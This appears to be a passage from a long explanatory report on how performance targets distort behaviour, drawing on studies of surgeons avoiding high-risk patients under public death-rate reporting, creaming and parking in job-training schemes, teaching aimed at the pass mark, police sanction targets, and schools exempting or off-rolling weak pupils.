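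People who feel strongly may also be more likely to reply. *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* reports a survey with only 44 respondents, a response rate of 17%. About 55% of them opposed publishing the death rates of individual surgeons, while 89% favoured publishing those of hospitals, but we don't know whether the 83% of trainees who didn't reply shared these views.

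### Angioplasty in states with and without reporting

Some American states publish death rates for angioplasty and others don't, so researchers can compare the two groups. The stakes are highest for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. Their risk of death is very high, but opening the artery early offers them the best chance of survival.

Shahian and colleagues review the main comparisons. Moscucci and colleagues compared angioplasty patients at 34 centres in New York, which publishes results, with those at eight in Michigan, which doesn't. Patients in shock made up 2.56% of the Michigan group and 0.38% of the New York group, and the median predicted death rate was 1.63% in Michigan hospitals and 0.76% in New York ones. Some of this gap may exist because New York defined shock much more strictly. The comparison also excludes patients who never had the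 procedure.

Apolito and colleagues avoided the second problem by using a national registry that included both treated and untreated shock patients. They compared 220 patients in New York with 325 in other states. After statistical adjustment, New York patients had about half the odds of having angioplasty as patients elsewhere.

Two larger studies started from all heart-attack patients, as Dranove and colleagues had done. Joynt and colleagues used Medicare records from 2002 to 2010 to compare three reporting states with seven others. In 2010 the odds of having angioplasty were 18% lower in the reporting states, and 21% lower for patients in shock or with a cardiac arrest. But the overall death rate among heart-attack patients was about the same in the reporting states as in the others. If doctors in the reporting states were withholding useful treatment, the harm was too small to show in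 the overall death rate, or better care for other patients offset it. Some of the procedures they didn't do might also have been futile.

Waldo and colleagues did find a difference in deaths. Using data from 2005 to 2011, they compared Massachusetts and New York, which reported results, with six north-eastern states that did not. Again, the odds of angioplasty were lower in the reporting states, by 19%. Patients there who had the procedure had 29% lower odds of dying in hospital, but those who did not have it had 30% higher odds of dying, and heart-attack patients as a whole had 21% higher odds. Shahian and colleagues call this a compelling demonstration of harm from risk aversion.

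The comparison between reporting and non-reporting states is strong evidence, but states differ in many other ways, so a change within one state is more informative. Massachusetts began public reporting in 2003. Joynt and colleagues found that before then, its heart-attack patients were about as likely to get angioplasty as patients in non-reporting states, and that afterwards they were less likely to get it. Shahian and colleagues describe the drop as significant, although the estimate for the later period is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 53% lower odds to 38% higher.

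McCabe and colleagues studied four large Massachusetts programmes that the state had publicly identified as having unusually high death rates. Afterwards, the predicted risk of their angioplasty patients fell by 18% relative to other hospitals. The fall was concentrated in patients who had neither shock nor the most severe type of heart attack, for whom doctors have more discretion. The study covers only people who had the procedure, so it can't show what happened to anyone these hospitals declined.

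The largest study, by Cavender and colleagues, found no sign of selection in 1.34 million angioplasties across the country between 2009 and 2011. The patients' average predicted risk was almost identical in reporting and non-reporting states (1.37% and 1.39%), and the odds of dying were 20% lower in the reporting states. This suggests that reporting may be associated with better care. But they acknowledge that they had no data on patients whom doctors did not treat, the group in which Waldo and colleagues found the extra deaths.

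### Studies that found little or no avoidance

Several studies of bypass surgery provide evidence against the claim that report cards led surgeons to turn away high-risk patients. An early argument for the claim was that New York's sickest patients were leaving the state. Omoigui and colleagues found that referrals from New York to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio rose from about 61 a year in 1980–1988 to 96 a year in 1989–1993, and that these patients were unusually ill. Shahian and colleagues objected that the second period begins almost two years before the first report card, and that its 482 patients were only 0.65% of the New Yorkers who had bypasses in those years. Peterson and colleagues found that the share of New York's Medicare bypass patients who had surgery out of state fell from between 12.5% and 14.3% a year before the report cards to 11.3% in 1992.

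High-risk operations in New York seem to have become more common, which on its face suggests that surgeons were not avoiding high-risk patients. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of bypass patients with a predicted risk of death above 7.5% rose by 73%, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients rose by 11%.

California began reporting bypass results in 2003. Li and colleagues found that average predicted risk stayed at about 3.05% up to 2006, while the actual death rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%. In north-west England, Bridgewater and colleagues studied 25,730 bypass patients between 1997 and 2005, as death rates became public, first for hospitals and then for surgeons. Predicted risk rose from 3.0% to 3.5%, while the actual death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%.

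Glance, Dick and colleagues (2008) asked which surgeons operated on the riskiest patients in New York between 1997 and 1999. For each surgeon, they divided the number of deaths by the number the risk formula predicted, so a lower ratio means better results. The journal's abstract gives 51,750 patients, while a government summary, *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, gives 57,150, treated by 189 surgeons at 33 hospitals. For each 10-point rise in a patient's predicted risk, the surgeon's ratio was 0.034 lower on average. High-risk patients therefore tended to have slightly better surgeons, a match that could make report cards useful.

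The government summary's title overstates this evidence. The study has no data from before reporting began or on patients whom surgeons refused, so it can't show whether surgeons became reluctant. The same pattern could arise from selection, since a surgeon who picks high-risk patients who are healthier than their records suggest will have a low ratio. So will a surgeon whose hospital records every possible illness. Glance and colleagues may well have found real matching, but their measure of quality depends on the same formula that surgeons can exploit by selecting patients.

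The most thorough study to find no selection comes from outside heart surgery. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) examined bowel cancer in England, where the health service began publishing death rates for named surgeons in June 2013. The published figures cover deaths within 90 days of a planned major operation to remove the tumour. The researchers started with all 111,431 people in the national audit diagnosed between April 2011 and March 2015, so patients stayed in the data even if a surgeon refused to operate on them.

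| Bowel-cancer patients in England | Before June 2013 | After June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a major operation | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Operations classed as urgent or emergency | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Predicted deaths after planned operations | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths after planned operations | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Deaths after urgent or emergency operations | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| Deaths within six months among patients without a major operation | 32.6% | 32.1% |

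Neither the first row nor predicted deaths fell, though at least one should have if surgeons had turned away risky patients. Surgeons could also have kept patients out of the published rate by classing planned operations as urgent, but the share classed as urgent hardly changed. They also did not pass more patients on to other hospitals. Deaths after planned operations fell faster than the existing trend, while deaths after emergency operations, which the published rates leave out, did not improve. Vallance and colleagues suggest that surgical teams paid more attention to preparation and aftercare, which is easier when an operation is planned.

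The share of planned operations performed on patients whose cancer had spread fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, which might be a sign of selection. But the researchers point out that American and European surgeons were operating less on such patients over the same period, and a 2013 change in how the audit recorded spread left more of that information missing.

The main weakness is the before-and-after design. Every surgeon in England came under the scheme at once, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. If surgeons were becoming more willing to operate on frail patients, avoidance could have cancelled out the increase and left the rates level. The flat trend in operations makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The audit had also been publishing death rates for whole hospitals since 2010. The study therefore shows the effect of adding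 surgeons' names to a system that was already public, and hospitals may have adjusted earlier.

Vallance and colleagues cite a survey of 293 English bowel surgeons, almost all of whom were concerned that colleagues might avoid high-risk patients. They had expected worse than what happened, which is a reason for caution about the surveys of heart doctors too, at least where doctors report what they think others are doing.

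### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure risk. The 73% rise in high-risk operations in New York is based on risk data that the hospitals supplied. Vallance and colleagues cite a 1990s study which found that more frequent recording of risk factors, or changes in their definitions, could explain about 40% of the fall in New York's risk-adjusted death rate. If so, some of the new high-risk patients may have been no sicker than earlier ones. Dranove and colleagues measured risk using past hospital costs, which surgeons couldn't alter, and found that patients became healthier. In the English bowel-cancer audit, audit staff entered the clinical data, and the surgeons' professional association had recommended that anaesthetists grade each patient's fitness. This makes the finding that predicted risk stayed flat there more believable.

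Surgeons also use information that no risk score contains. Waterworth, Soon and colleagues (2008), in *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, followed 382 people referred for planned heart surgery at one English hospital in 2002–2003. The surgeons did not operate on 49 of them, in about two thirds of cases because the risk was too high. Yet many of the 49 had low scores on EuroSCORE, a standard formula for surgical risk, so the surgeons were using their own judgement. After two years, 71% of the 49 were alive, compared with 95% of those who had surgery. The researchers had no figures from before surgeons expected their results to be published, and could not determine how many of the refused patients an operation would have saved. But their findings show that a risk score can miss much of what surgeons act on, so a stable average score is weak evidence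 that surgeons aren't selecting easier cases.

Statewide averages can also hide selection by weaker providers. California's average predicted risk did not change, but Romano and colleagues found that hospitals with unusually high death rates took patients with about 25% lower predicted risk after the reports appeared. In New York and Pennsylvania, the shift came from nonteaching hospitals. If the patients whom weaker hospitals avoid go to better ones, selection does no harm and may help. This is probably easier to arrange for a planned operation, where a patient can wait for a second opinion. Someone in cardiogenic shock has no time to find another doctor, which may be why the angioplasty studies show the clearest harm.

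The incentive may also be stronger in angioplasty. Deaths are rare overall, and most occur among heart-attack patients. At New York's median predicted rate of 0.76%, a doctor would expect one death in about 130 patients, so a few patients in shock could decide his ranking. It is less clear whether the ranking matters to him. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) surveyed New York cardiologists in 2011. Shahian and colleagues report that only 25% said the surgeons' report cards had a moderate or substantial effect on their referrals. A surgeon with a poor score would then lose few patients, though he might still fear for his job or reputation.

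Better surgery and selection of healthier patients could both have occurred in New York. The adjusted death rate fell by 1.72 percentage points between 1989 and 1992. If changes in recording account for 40% of that fall, about one point remains to be explained. Dranove and colleagues measured a shift towards healthier patients, judged by past costs, of at most about 5%. If deaths fell in proportion to those costs, the shift would lower a death rate of 4.17% by only about 0.2 points. This estimate is rough because past costs are a poor guide to surgical risk and selection on unrecorded illness could have a larger effect. Still, selection would have to be much stronger than they measured to explain the whole fall.

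Shahian and colleagues concluded in 2017 that public reporting does lead doctors to withhold high-risk treatment, and that the evidence is much more consistent for angioplasty than for heart surgery. In August 2026, Leivaditis and colleagues credited public reporting with modest improvements in outcomes but called risk aversion its most consistently documented unintended consequence. They based that judgement partly on the surveys and did not formally assess bias in the studies they used, so their review doesn't settle the dispute over bypass surgery. They also reported that doctors became less reluctant to treat heart-attack patients in shock where officials stopped counting those patients in the published death rates, which suggests that doctors had not been declining them on medical grounds alone.

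## Giving effort only to cases that can count as successes: job training, schools and police

Most state schools have to teach the pupils who live nearby, and many employment agencies have to take whichever clients the government sends. They can't turn away hard cases as a surgeon can, but they decide how much time each case gets. Governments often judge them by how many people reach a threshold, such as a pass mark for pupils or six months in a job for clients. Schools and agencies can then raise their scores most by focusing on people who are just short of the threshold.

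### How a pass mark directs effort

In this invented example, a teacher has ten hours for extra lessons and three pupils who could benefit from them. The pass mark is 50.

| Pupil | Mark without extra lessons | Marks gained per hour | Mark after ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 70 | 1 | 80 |
| Ben | 45 | 1 | 55 |
| Carla | 20 | 2 | 40 |

If the school's score is the average mark, the teacher should spend all ten hours on Carla, who learns fastest. That raises the average from 45 to 51.7. If the score is the share of pupils who pass, the teacher should spend the ten hours on Ben. That raises the number of passes from one to two, although he learns half as much as Carla would have. Spending the time on Carla or Asha would add no passes, because Carla would still fail and Asha would have passed anyway.

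A real teacher can only estimate the marks. Let m be a pupil's expected mark, c the pass mark, g the number of marks an hour of teaching adds, and σ the standard deviation of luck on the day. If luck follows a normal distribution, the pupil passes with probability Φ((m − c)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One more hour raises that probability by about

gφ((m − c)/σ) / σ

where φ is the bell-shaped normal curve. What the pupil learns still matters, since g is in the formula, but φ is largest for a pupil exactly at the pass mark and almost zero for one far above or below it. If σ is 5 marks, ten hours raise Ben's chance of passing from 16% to 84%. They raise Carla's from almost nothing to about 2%.

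This incentive weakens as marks become less predictable. If σ were 20 marks, the next hour would add 1.9 percentage points to Ben's chance, 1.3 to Carla's and 1.2 to Asha's, so the teacher would give up much less by helping Carla or Asha instead. The teacher's choice also depends on the pass mark. If it were 25, Carla would be just short of it and would get the first three hours.

An agent that is scored on an average and can choose its cases gains by dropping the worst ones. A teacher who is scored on how many pupils pass, and who can't choose the class, may neglect the strongest pupils as well as the weakest.

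### American job-training centres

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) created a programme for low-income Americans, with more than 600 local centres. They offered classroom training, subsidised jobs at private firms and help looking for work. The Act required them to serve people who could benefit from training and were most in need of it, but the neediest people are not necessarily those who benefit most.

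*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) describes how the government scored the centres. The main measures were the share of trainees who had a job, either on leaving the programme or 13 weeks later, and the average wage of those who did. Each year the federal government set a standard for each measure and gave the states a formula for adjusting it to the local economy and the kinds of people a centre served. A centre that met its standards could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget, which it had to spend on later trainees, not on staff bonuses.

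In the economists' model, such a prize can distort the choices of even a centre that cares only about its trainees' lifetime earnings. In a year without the prize, the centre might take people who will find jobs quickly, even though it provides less benefit that way, because winning would give it more to spend on useful training the following year. If the prize is large and few centres win it, many distort their work and gain nothing. The whole programme can then achieve less than it would have without any standards. These results depend on the short-run measures being a poor guide to long-run benefit.

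Heckman and colleagues could test that condition because the government had run an experiment at 16 centres. The experiment randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group that could use the services or a control group that could not for the next 18 months. The economists defined 43 overlapping groups of applicants by characteristics such as age, schooling and receipt of welfare. For each group, they estimated how much the programme had raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, and compared that gain with the group's results on the short-run measures.

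The groups that did best on the short-run measures did not reliably gain the most, and in many comparisons they gained less. In one comparison, a group whose hourly wage on leaving was a dollar higher gained about $465 more over 18 months, but the standard error was $395, and wages explained only 3% of the variation in gains. Employment at 13 weeks was a somewhat better guide, since it was associated with larger earnings gains among men. But wages measured at 13 weeks were usually a worse guide to gains than wages measured on leaving.

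Training can lead people to further study, which lowers their earnings at first but raises them later. A centre that persuades a trainee to go to college may therefore have helped her a great deal but have no job placement to report.

Estimates for small groups are imprecise, which alone would make the relationship look weaker than it is. But three of the five other studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed had strongly negative findings, and the other two had mixed ones. The most favourable study covered a programme that trained similar people for a single occupation, where further education was less likely to confuse the short-run results.

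If short-run outcomes barely predict benefit, an agency that picks people by those outcomes produces about as much total benefit as one that picks at random. The economists' other results are consistent with this. Women on welfare had poorer job prospects than other women but seemed to gain more from the programme, so creaming would have been slightly wasteful. Men who already had a job when they applied seemed to gain more than other men, so creaming would have been slightly efficient. Most differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

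Heckman and colleagues also compared the whole range of earnings in the experiment's treatment and control groups, assuming that training did not change people's earnings rank. Women in the lowest fifth earned nothing over 18 months with or without the programme. The gain was positive and roughly constant from there up to the 90th percentile. Heckman and colleagues conclude that creaming made little difference to efficiency and that objections to it must rest on fairness. They add that serving the hard cases instead would reduce efficiency only slightly, but this is true only up to a point, because the women in the lowest fifth gained nothing that the experiment could detect in that time.

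### Whom the caseworkers chose

Caseworkers can have an incentive to cream without acting on it. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) studied everyone who applied over two years to one centre in Corpus Christi, Texas. They used each applicant's characteristics to predict her earnings over the next 18 months and her long-run gain from training, then checked which applicants the caseworkers had accepted.

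The caseworkers preferred the applicants who were least likely to find work, which is the opposite of creaming. There was only weak evidence that they favoured people who would gain more. The three economists suggest that the caseworkers sympathised with the neediest and may have favoured them even more without the performance standards. The study can't confirm this, because it has no period without standards for comparison, and Corpus Christi may not resemble the other centres.

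Other studies of the programme, which Heckman and colleagues review, do find signs of creaming. Heckman and Smith followed people at four centres from eligibility to enrolment. Many people with little schooling never applied because they had not heard of the programme, so their absence is little evidence of creaming. But even among accepted applicants, black people, people without a high-school diploma, people from poorer families and those without recent work were less likely to be enrolled. Staff had the most influence at this last step, though some applicants may have changed their minds.

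In Tennessee, Anderson and colleagues estimated that 70.7% of trainees found jobs, and that only 61.6% would have done so if the centres had drawn trainees at random from everyone eligible. This suggests modest creaming, but the difference also reflects people's own decisions about whether to apply. Barnow and Smith's review of the wider literature, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (2004), concluded that performance systems had induced creaming and other strategic responses, and had mostly failed to direct effort towards greater benefit.

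One possible reason for the difference is that the prize went to the centre, so a caseworker in Corpus Christi lost nothing personally by accepting an unpromising applicant. Managers could change that, as in Cook County, Illinois, where the centre passed its targets on to training providers through performance-based contracts and demanded more of them than the state demanded of the centre. Heinrich found that caseworkers and managers there knew the targets well and put great weight on cheap placements. A provider's past cost per placement was the most important factor in winning a new contract. A provider that took on harder clients without extra money would therefore have risked losing its next contract, whatever its staff preferred.

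### Parking in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid firms separately for each client. The government hired mainly private firms to find work for long-term unemployed people, and divided claimants at random among the two or three firms in each region. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, explain that firms earned a small fee for each new client until April 2014, but most of the money came later. A firm received its main payment when a client had worked for three or six months, then a further sum every four weeks while the job lasted, up to a limit that never exceeded two years.

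A firm could not refuse a client, but it could give her very little help. The government tried to prevent this by sorting claimants into nine groups, based on the type of benefit they received, and paying more for groups it thought were harder to place. But within a group, a firm earned the same for a client who was nearly ready to work as for one who needed months of expensive support. Firms also promised a minimum level of service, but some of the promises were too vague to enforce, and many clients didn't know what their firm had promised or how to complain.

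The official evaluation found that firms were creaming and parking despite the different payments. Some firms had replaced the government's groups with their own traffic-light ratings. One provider told Rees and colleagues that staff saw "green" clients once or twice a week and "amber" clients at least once a fortnight, while a "red" client might get a phone call once a month. The same provider said that people avoided the word "parking" but that it was happening.

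These ratings fit only part of the theory. The pass-mark calculation correctly predicts that red clients get little attention, but it also predicts that green clients get less than amber ones if they are almost certain to find work unaided. Perhaps green clients still needed some help, or the firms could not tell who would have found work without it. Firms may also have wanted to place people quickly because they earned more for each month a client was in work. If many green clients would have found jobs anyway, the government paid for results that the firms did not cause.

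This evidence comes mostly from interviews with people who had no obvious reason to invent a practice that reflected badly on their own industry. It is stronger evidence that parking happened than that payment by results caused it. Carter and Whitworth acknowledge that public employment services also fail people with serious difficulties, and that any provider may be unable to cure an illness or create local jobs.

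Dutch contracts offer a better test of the incentive, because its strength changed. Between 2002 and 2005, the Netherlands gradually moved from paying private providers partly for results to paying them entirely for results. Koning and Heinrich compared how outcomes changed for groups of clients whose contracts had switched and for groups whose contracts had not. Besides the creaming already described, they found that full payment by results seems to have raised placements among the more employable clients without making their jobs last longer. Providers responding to a placement bonus would produce this pattern, because the bonus rewards getting someone into a job and the extra effort goes to the clients most likely to find one.

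### Pupils near the pass mark

American schools came under a similar incentive in 2002, when they began to be judged under the No Child Left Behind Act by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" standard in reading and mathematics. Chicago had introduced comparable rules in 1996. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared pupils tested after each reform with pupils who had similar earlier marks but were tested before it, to see which pupils' marks rose. Comparing school averages would not have shown this, because an average can rise even if the weakest pupils do not improve.

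After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest pupils. Some other change in Chicago's schools might have produced this pattern once, but it is less likely that other changes produced it twice, six years apart.

The same result could arise if teachers had changed their lessons in a way that happened to suit average pupils. Neal and Schanzenbach could examine this because the required standard differed between grades and years. If teachers were aiming at the pass mark, different pupils should gain when the mark moved. The results suggest that teachers did shift attention towards pupils near the current standard, but the researchers inferred this from test scores and did not observe how teachers spent their time. The finding that the weakest pupils did not gain doesn't mean that the reforms made them worse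 off.

Research on other school systems has produced mixed findings about which pupils gain, perhaps partly because some tests are harder to pass than others. A teacher who concentrates on pupils just below the pass mark will narrow the gap between weak and strong pupils in a state with an easy test, where those pupils are among the weakest, but widen it in a state with a hard test. A study could therefore find that the weakest pupils gained most even if every teacher was aiming at the pass mark. Studies also differ in whether they use the test that determines the school's score or a separate one, and lessons aimed at the first may do little to improve results on the second. Schools can also raise their pass rate by keeping weak pupils out of the test.

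### Police and "offences brought to justice"

In 2002 the British government told the police and other criminal-justice agencies to increase the number of cases that ended in a sanction from 1.03 million to 1.25 million by 2007–08. Convictions counted towards this target, known as "offences brought to justice", but so did fixed-penalty notices and formal warnings. A warning for a minor offence added as much to the total as a conviction for burglary.

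Critics said that this drew officers towards minor offences that were easy to solve, many of them committed by children. In CYP Now's *Are police picking on young people to meet targets?*, Tim Bateman of the crime-reduction charity Nacro argued that the target could change only cases in which an officer might otherwise have had an informal word, because the police would have prosecuted serious offenders anyway. Such cases tend to involve minor offences by people who have not been in trouble before, and Bateman thought the target was most likely to affect children, especially girls.

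His argument resembles the pass-mark calculation. A burglar whom the police already have enough evidence to charge is like Asha, because he will count whatever they do. A crime with no witnesses is like Carla, because weeks of work may produce nothing. The police can count a teenager caught shoplifting as a success just by filling in a form. In policing, though, a case counts because an officer chooses a formal response. The police can therefore add easy cases without dropping any hard ones, and the teenager gets a record that she might otherwise have avoided.

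CYP Now's *Government targets criminalise young people* reports Nacro's analysis of government figures, which found that low-level offences by young people rose by 38.9% between 2003 and 2006, while serious ones rose by 19%. Bateman's argument predicts this faster growth in minor offences. But the figures cover only offences that came to official attention, so they can't separate a change in police behaviour from a change in young people's behaviour. A comparison with young adults would help, because their recorded offences had followed nearly the same trend as children's up to 2003.

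According to CYP Now's *Government defends justice target despite service criticism*, the Home Office was worried about the number of young people arrested for minor crimes, but the criminal-justice minister, Baroness Scotland, said the target was not to blame and called it a success. A higher count of sanctions doesn't show whether she or Nacro was right, because we would expect one in either case.

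The target probably brought more children into the justice system for minor offences, because the mechanism is simple and the timing fits. The evidence that officers neglected serious crime to pursue minor cases is much weaker. The number of serious offences by young people also rose, and none of these figures shows how officers divided their time.

### Easy cases without a target

People sometimes choose easy cases even when no score rewards it. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2020) examined how doctors in a hospital emergency department picked their next patient from the non-urgent patients who were waiting. It found that doctors were more likely to choose easier patients as the workload grew.

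Favouring easy cases when busy seemed at first to let doctors get through more patients in a shift. But after adjusting for how complicated the patients were, the researchers found that doctors who did this got less done. These doctors also improved less with experience, presumably because doctors learn more from hard cases. In laboratory experiments, people also chose easier tasks under a heavier load, which the researchers traced to tiredness and the sense of progress from finishing something.

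Fast Company reports that the idea came from three of the researchers discussing their own habit of putting off hard work, such as writing a paper, to do easy work, such as preparing a routine class. A hospital may count the patients each doctor sees, so the emergency department findings alone can't rule out that doctors were responding to being measured, but the experiments make that explanation less necessary.

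An adviser with too many clients might therefore neglect the hardest ones even on a fixed salary and with no placement target. To show that a score caused the neglect, researchers need to see the neglect grow when the score is introduced or when more money depends on it. The Dutch and Chicago studies compare cases under weaker and stronger incentives. The interviews with British employment providers don't, and the English police figures allow only a comparison between periods.

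## Removing hard cases from the count: school tests, doctors' pay and transplant lists

A school that can't bring its weakest pupils up to the pass mark may be able to leave them out of the calculation. Doctors can leave out patients who miss a treatment target, and transplant centres can leave out candidates who might not survive long after an operation. This raises the score by shrinking its denominator, the number of cases counted.

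### What one exemption is worth

Suppose a family doctor has 100 patients with high blood pressure (the figures are invented), and part of her pay depends on the share whose blood pressure she brings under control. The target is 80%, and she has managed it for 70 patients. She can reach the target by treating ten more successfully, or by exempting 13 of the other 30 from the count, because 70 out of 87 is just over 80%.

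More generally, if N of the D patients who count are successes, the score is S = N/D. Turning one failure into a success raises the score by 1/D. Striking one failure off the count raises it by

N/(D − 1) − N/D = S/(D − 1)

With many patients, an exemption therefore raises the score about S times as much as a success does. At a score of 50%, the doctor needs two exemptions to match one success. At 90%, ten exemptions match nine successes. An exemption may take her a minute, while the treatment takes months. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer who leaves failed test runs out of a reported average.

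A surgeon who refuses patients has to predict who will die, but a doctor who exempts patients after seeing their results can exempt only those who would have counted as failures.

Exemption rules exist because people would otherwise be penalised for things they can't change or rewarded for doing harm. Without them, a school would be judged on the English marks of a child who had arrived from abroad a few months earlier, and a doctor might press drugs on a dying patient to meet a target. England's Department for Education lets schools ask for such children to be left out of their results. In one round, it accepted 4,693 of 5,127 requests. It refused some of the others because the child had started at an English school before the cut-off date or had come from a country where English is an official language.

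The department can check those facts in its own records. An official would find it much harder to decide whether a child has a learning disability or whether a patient is too frail for a drug. The people who know enough to judge are usually the child's teachers and the patient's doctor, and their own scores may depend on the answer.

### Pupils placed in exempt categories

Florida began testing pupils in 1996–97 to evaluate its schools. The state ignored the scores of pupils with most kinds of disability, including learning disabilities, but counted those of pupils with speech or language impairments. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) examined whether schools responded by classifying more of their weak pupils as disabled. The study followed children up to eighth grade in six large counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99. It compared each child's classification in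 different years, so lasting differences between children could not explain any increase.

The share of pupils in exempt categories was 7.3% at the start, 8.8% in the last year before the tests and 10.8% at the end. The share was already rising before the tests, so the two economists allowed for separate trends among low-income pupils (those eligible for free school lunches) and other pupils. They estimated that the tests raised the share by 4.8 percentage points among low-income pupils and 0.9 points among the rest. In two counties where they also had earlier test scores, the same method gave 2.8 and 1.2 points. Children with low marks in mathematics the year before were the most likely to be reclassified, and schools with many poor pupils reclassified more of them.

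Simple counts suggest a smaller effect. Fourth grade was the first in which the results had consequences for schools. Among low-income third-graders without an exempt classification, the share who had one by the following year rose from 3.3% before the tests to 3.8% afterwards. There was no clear change in the neighbouring grades, or among better-off pupils in any of these grades. A general increase in diagnosing disabilities would probably not appear in just one grade. But half a percentage point a year is too little to explain a rise of 4.8 points alone, so the evidence that schools reclassified pupils is stronger than the evidence on how many they reclassified.

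In another analysis, Figlio and Getzler looked only at children who had a learning disability on their record or belonged to a category that still had to take the test. Low performers in this group became more likely to move into the exempt category. Schools that had only become better at noticing disabilities would have less reason to relabel children who already had a diagnosis. Money is another possible motive for such labels. Figlio and Getzler cite Cullen's finding that financial incentives explained nearly 40% of the growth in disability rates in Texas, but Florida made no major change to special-education funding in these years.

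None of this shows that any particular child was wrongly placed in special education, and some may have needed it all along. Figlio and Getzler accept this, but note that many states limit the number of pupils per special-education teacher, so a school that gives one child a place may be denying it to another who needs it more. They did not measure how the reclassified children fared afterwards.

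Chicago's 1996 reforms gave schools a similar incentive. *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement* (Cohen, 2007) explains that a school's earlier results determined how far it could escape sanctions by placing more pupils in special education. Jacob, whose work Figlio and Getzler compare with their own, found that low-achieving pupils in struggling schools were the most likely to be placed in special education. By 1998 the share of pupils in special education was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than earlier trends and pupils' characteristics would predict, a relative rise of 14% to 24%. Among sixth-graders with marks in the bottom quarter nationally, placements rose by 50% in the lowest-performing schools, by about 32% in middling ones and not at all in the best. A citywide change in diagnosis would not easily explain why placements rose most in the schools under the most pressure.

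Cullen and Reback studied Texas schools using the thresholds in the state's reward system, where a slightly higher pass rate could earn a school a better rating. According to Figlio and Getzler, the Texas study too found that schools influenced which pupils were counted.

Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* also reports how pupils in Texas fared later. Those whose schools had risked falling below the minimum standard were more likely to graduate from a four-year college, and they earned more at 25. Higher-performing schools that were trying for a favourable rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting low scorers, who were later less likely to have completed college and earned less. Exempting a failing pupil raises a school's score nearly as much as getting that pupil to pass, but only when the score is already high, which may help to explain the difference.

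When Texas began counting pupils in special education in its school ratings, schools kept some of them out of the count by giving more individual exemptions from the test, especially to those with low past scores. Being excluded made pupils less likely to finish high school and less likely to have jobs as adults. Schools may put less effort into teaching pupils whose results won't affect their rating.

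The No Child Left Behind Act made schools across the country count pupils with disabilities, and it set a separate target for that group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then have a reason to label some stronger pupils as disabled too. A capable child with mild dyslexia, for example, would raise the disability group's pass rate.

### Suspensions during the tests

A school can also keep a pupil out of a test by suspending her that week. Figlio studied 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools in which the school suspended two pupils (Education Week, 2006). In 60% of them, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Comparing two pupils from the same incident removes much of the difference in what they did, though one may still have been more to blame.

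Lower-achieving pupils were suspended for 2.35 days on average, compared with 1.91 for the others. Schools punished them more harshly all year, which could reflect worse behaviour or a poorer record. But the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades whose results counted. An innocent explanation would require low achievers in those grades to behave worse than usual just when the tests took place.

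Figlio had earlier found, in work that he and Getzler cite, that the tests led schools to give low-performing pupils fewer and shorter suspensions in the weeks beforehand. The two findings are consistent if schools wanted these pupils in class while there was time to prepare them and were more willing to send them home once testing started.

Florida's education department replied that excluding low achievers would no longer help schools, because the state had based rewards on improvement since 2002. This protects weak pupils who are improving quickly. Under the acceptance rule, however, a school still gains by leaving out any pupil, weak or strong, who is likely to improve less than its average.

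### English pupils who leave before their exams

English pupils take GCSEs, their main school exams, at the end of year 11, when they are about 16. A school can, on request, have a pupil removed from its results if she was not on its roll at the January census, and the Department for Education accepted all 328 such requests in the round described above. A pupil who leaves in the autumn therefore does not affect her old school's results the following summer.

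*Off-rolling* means taking a pupil off the roll without formally excluding her, when this mainly benefits the school. The schools inspectorate, Ofsted, looked for it with a statistical model that predicted how many pupils each school would lose between years 10 and 11, based on the pupils' poverty, special needs, sex and earlier marks. Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2018) reports that 300 of the 2,900 schools that lost pupils had exceptionally high numbers of leavers, though it adds that a few families moving house could account for some of these. A follow-up, Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2019), counts more than 19,000 leavers between January 2016 and January 2017. Ofsted did not know where about half of them had gone.

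A pupil's lack of a recorded destination is weak evidence of off-rolling. Schools Week reports that the research group FFT Education Datalab started with about 22,000 children who had left a mainstream state school between years 7 and 11 and never reappeared in state education. About 30% had earned qualifications in private schools, colleges or other recognised settings. Datalab estimated that between 50% and 60% of the remaining 15,400 had left England or died. That left between 6,200 and 7,700 children, and some of their parents may have chosen to teach them at home.

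In February 2026 the government announced that it would build an internal database to identify schools with suspicious patterns of departures. Inspectors who find bad practice are likely to give the school a poor grade for leadership. Schools Week's *Off-rolling curbs welcomed, but warnings over ‘gaps in data’* reports that Jon Andrews of the Education Policy Institute, a think tank, welcomed the plan but warned that such data cannot show whether any individual move was in the child's interest. Schools don't have to give a reason for a departure unless it is a permanent exclusion, and there is no national record of *managed moves*, in which schools and parents agree to transfer a pupil instead of excluding her. The institute had earlier found tens of thousands of unexplained moves each year, and poorer children were more likely to be affected.

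One example of off-rolling in new government guidance is sending a pupil to off-site alternative provision when that "is not in their best interest" (Schools Week, *Don’t prioritise managed moves over waiting list pupils, schools told*, May 2026). The same transfer can therefore be proper for one pupil and off-rolling for another, and both would look the same in a register of transfers.

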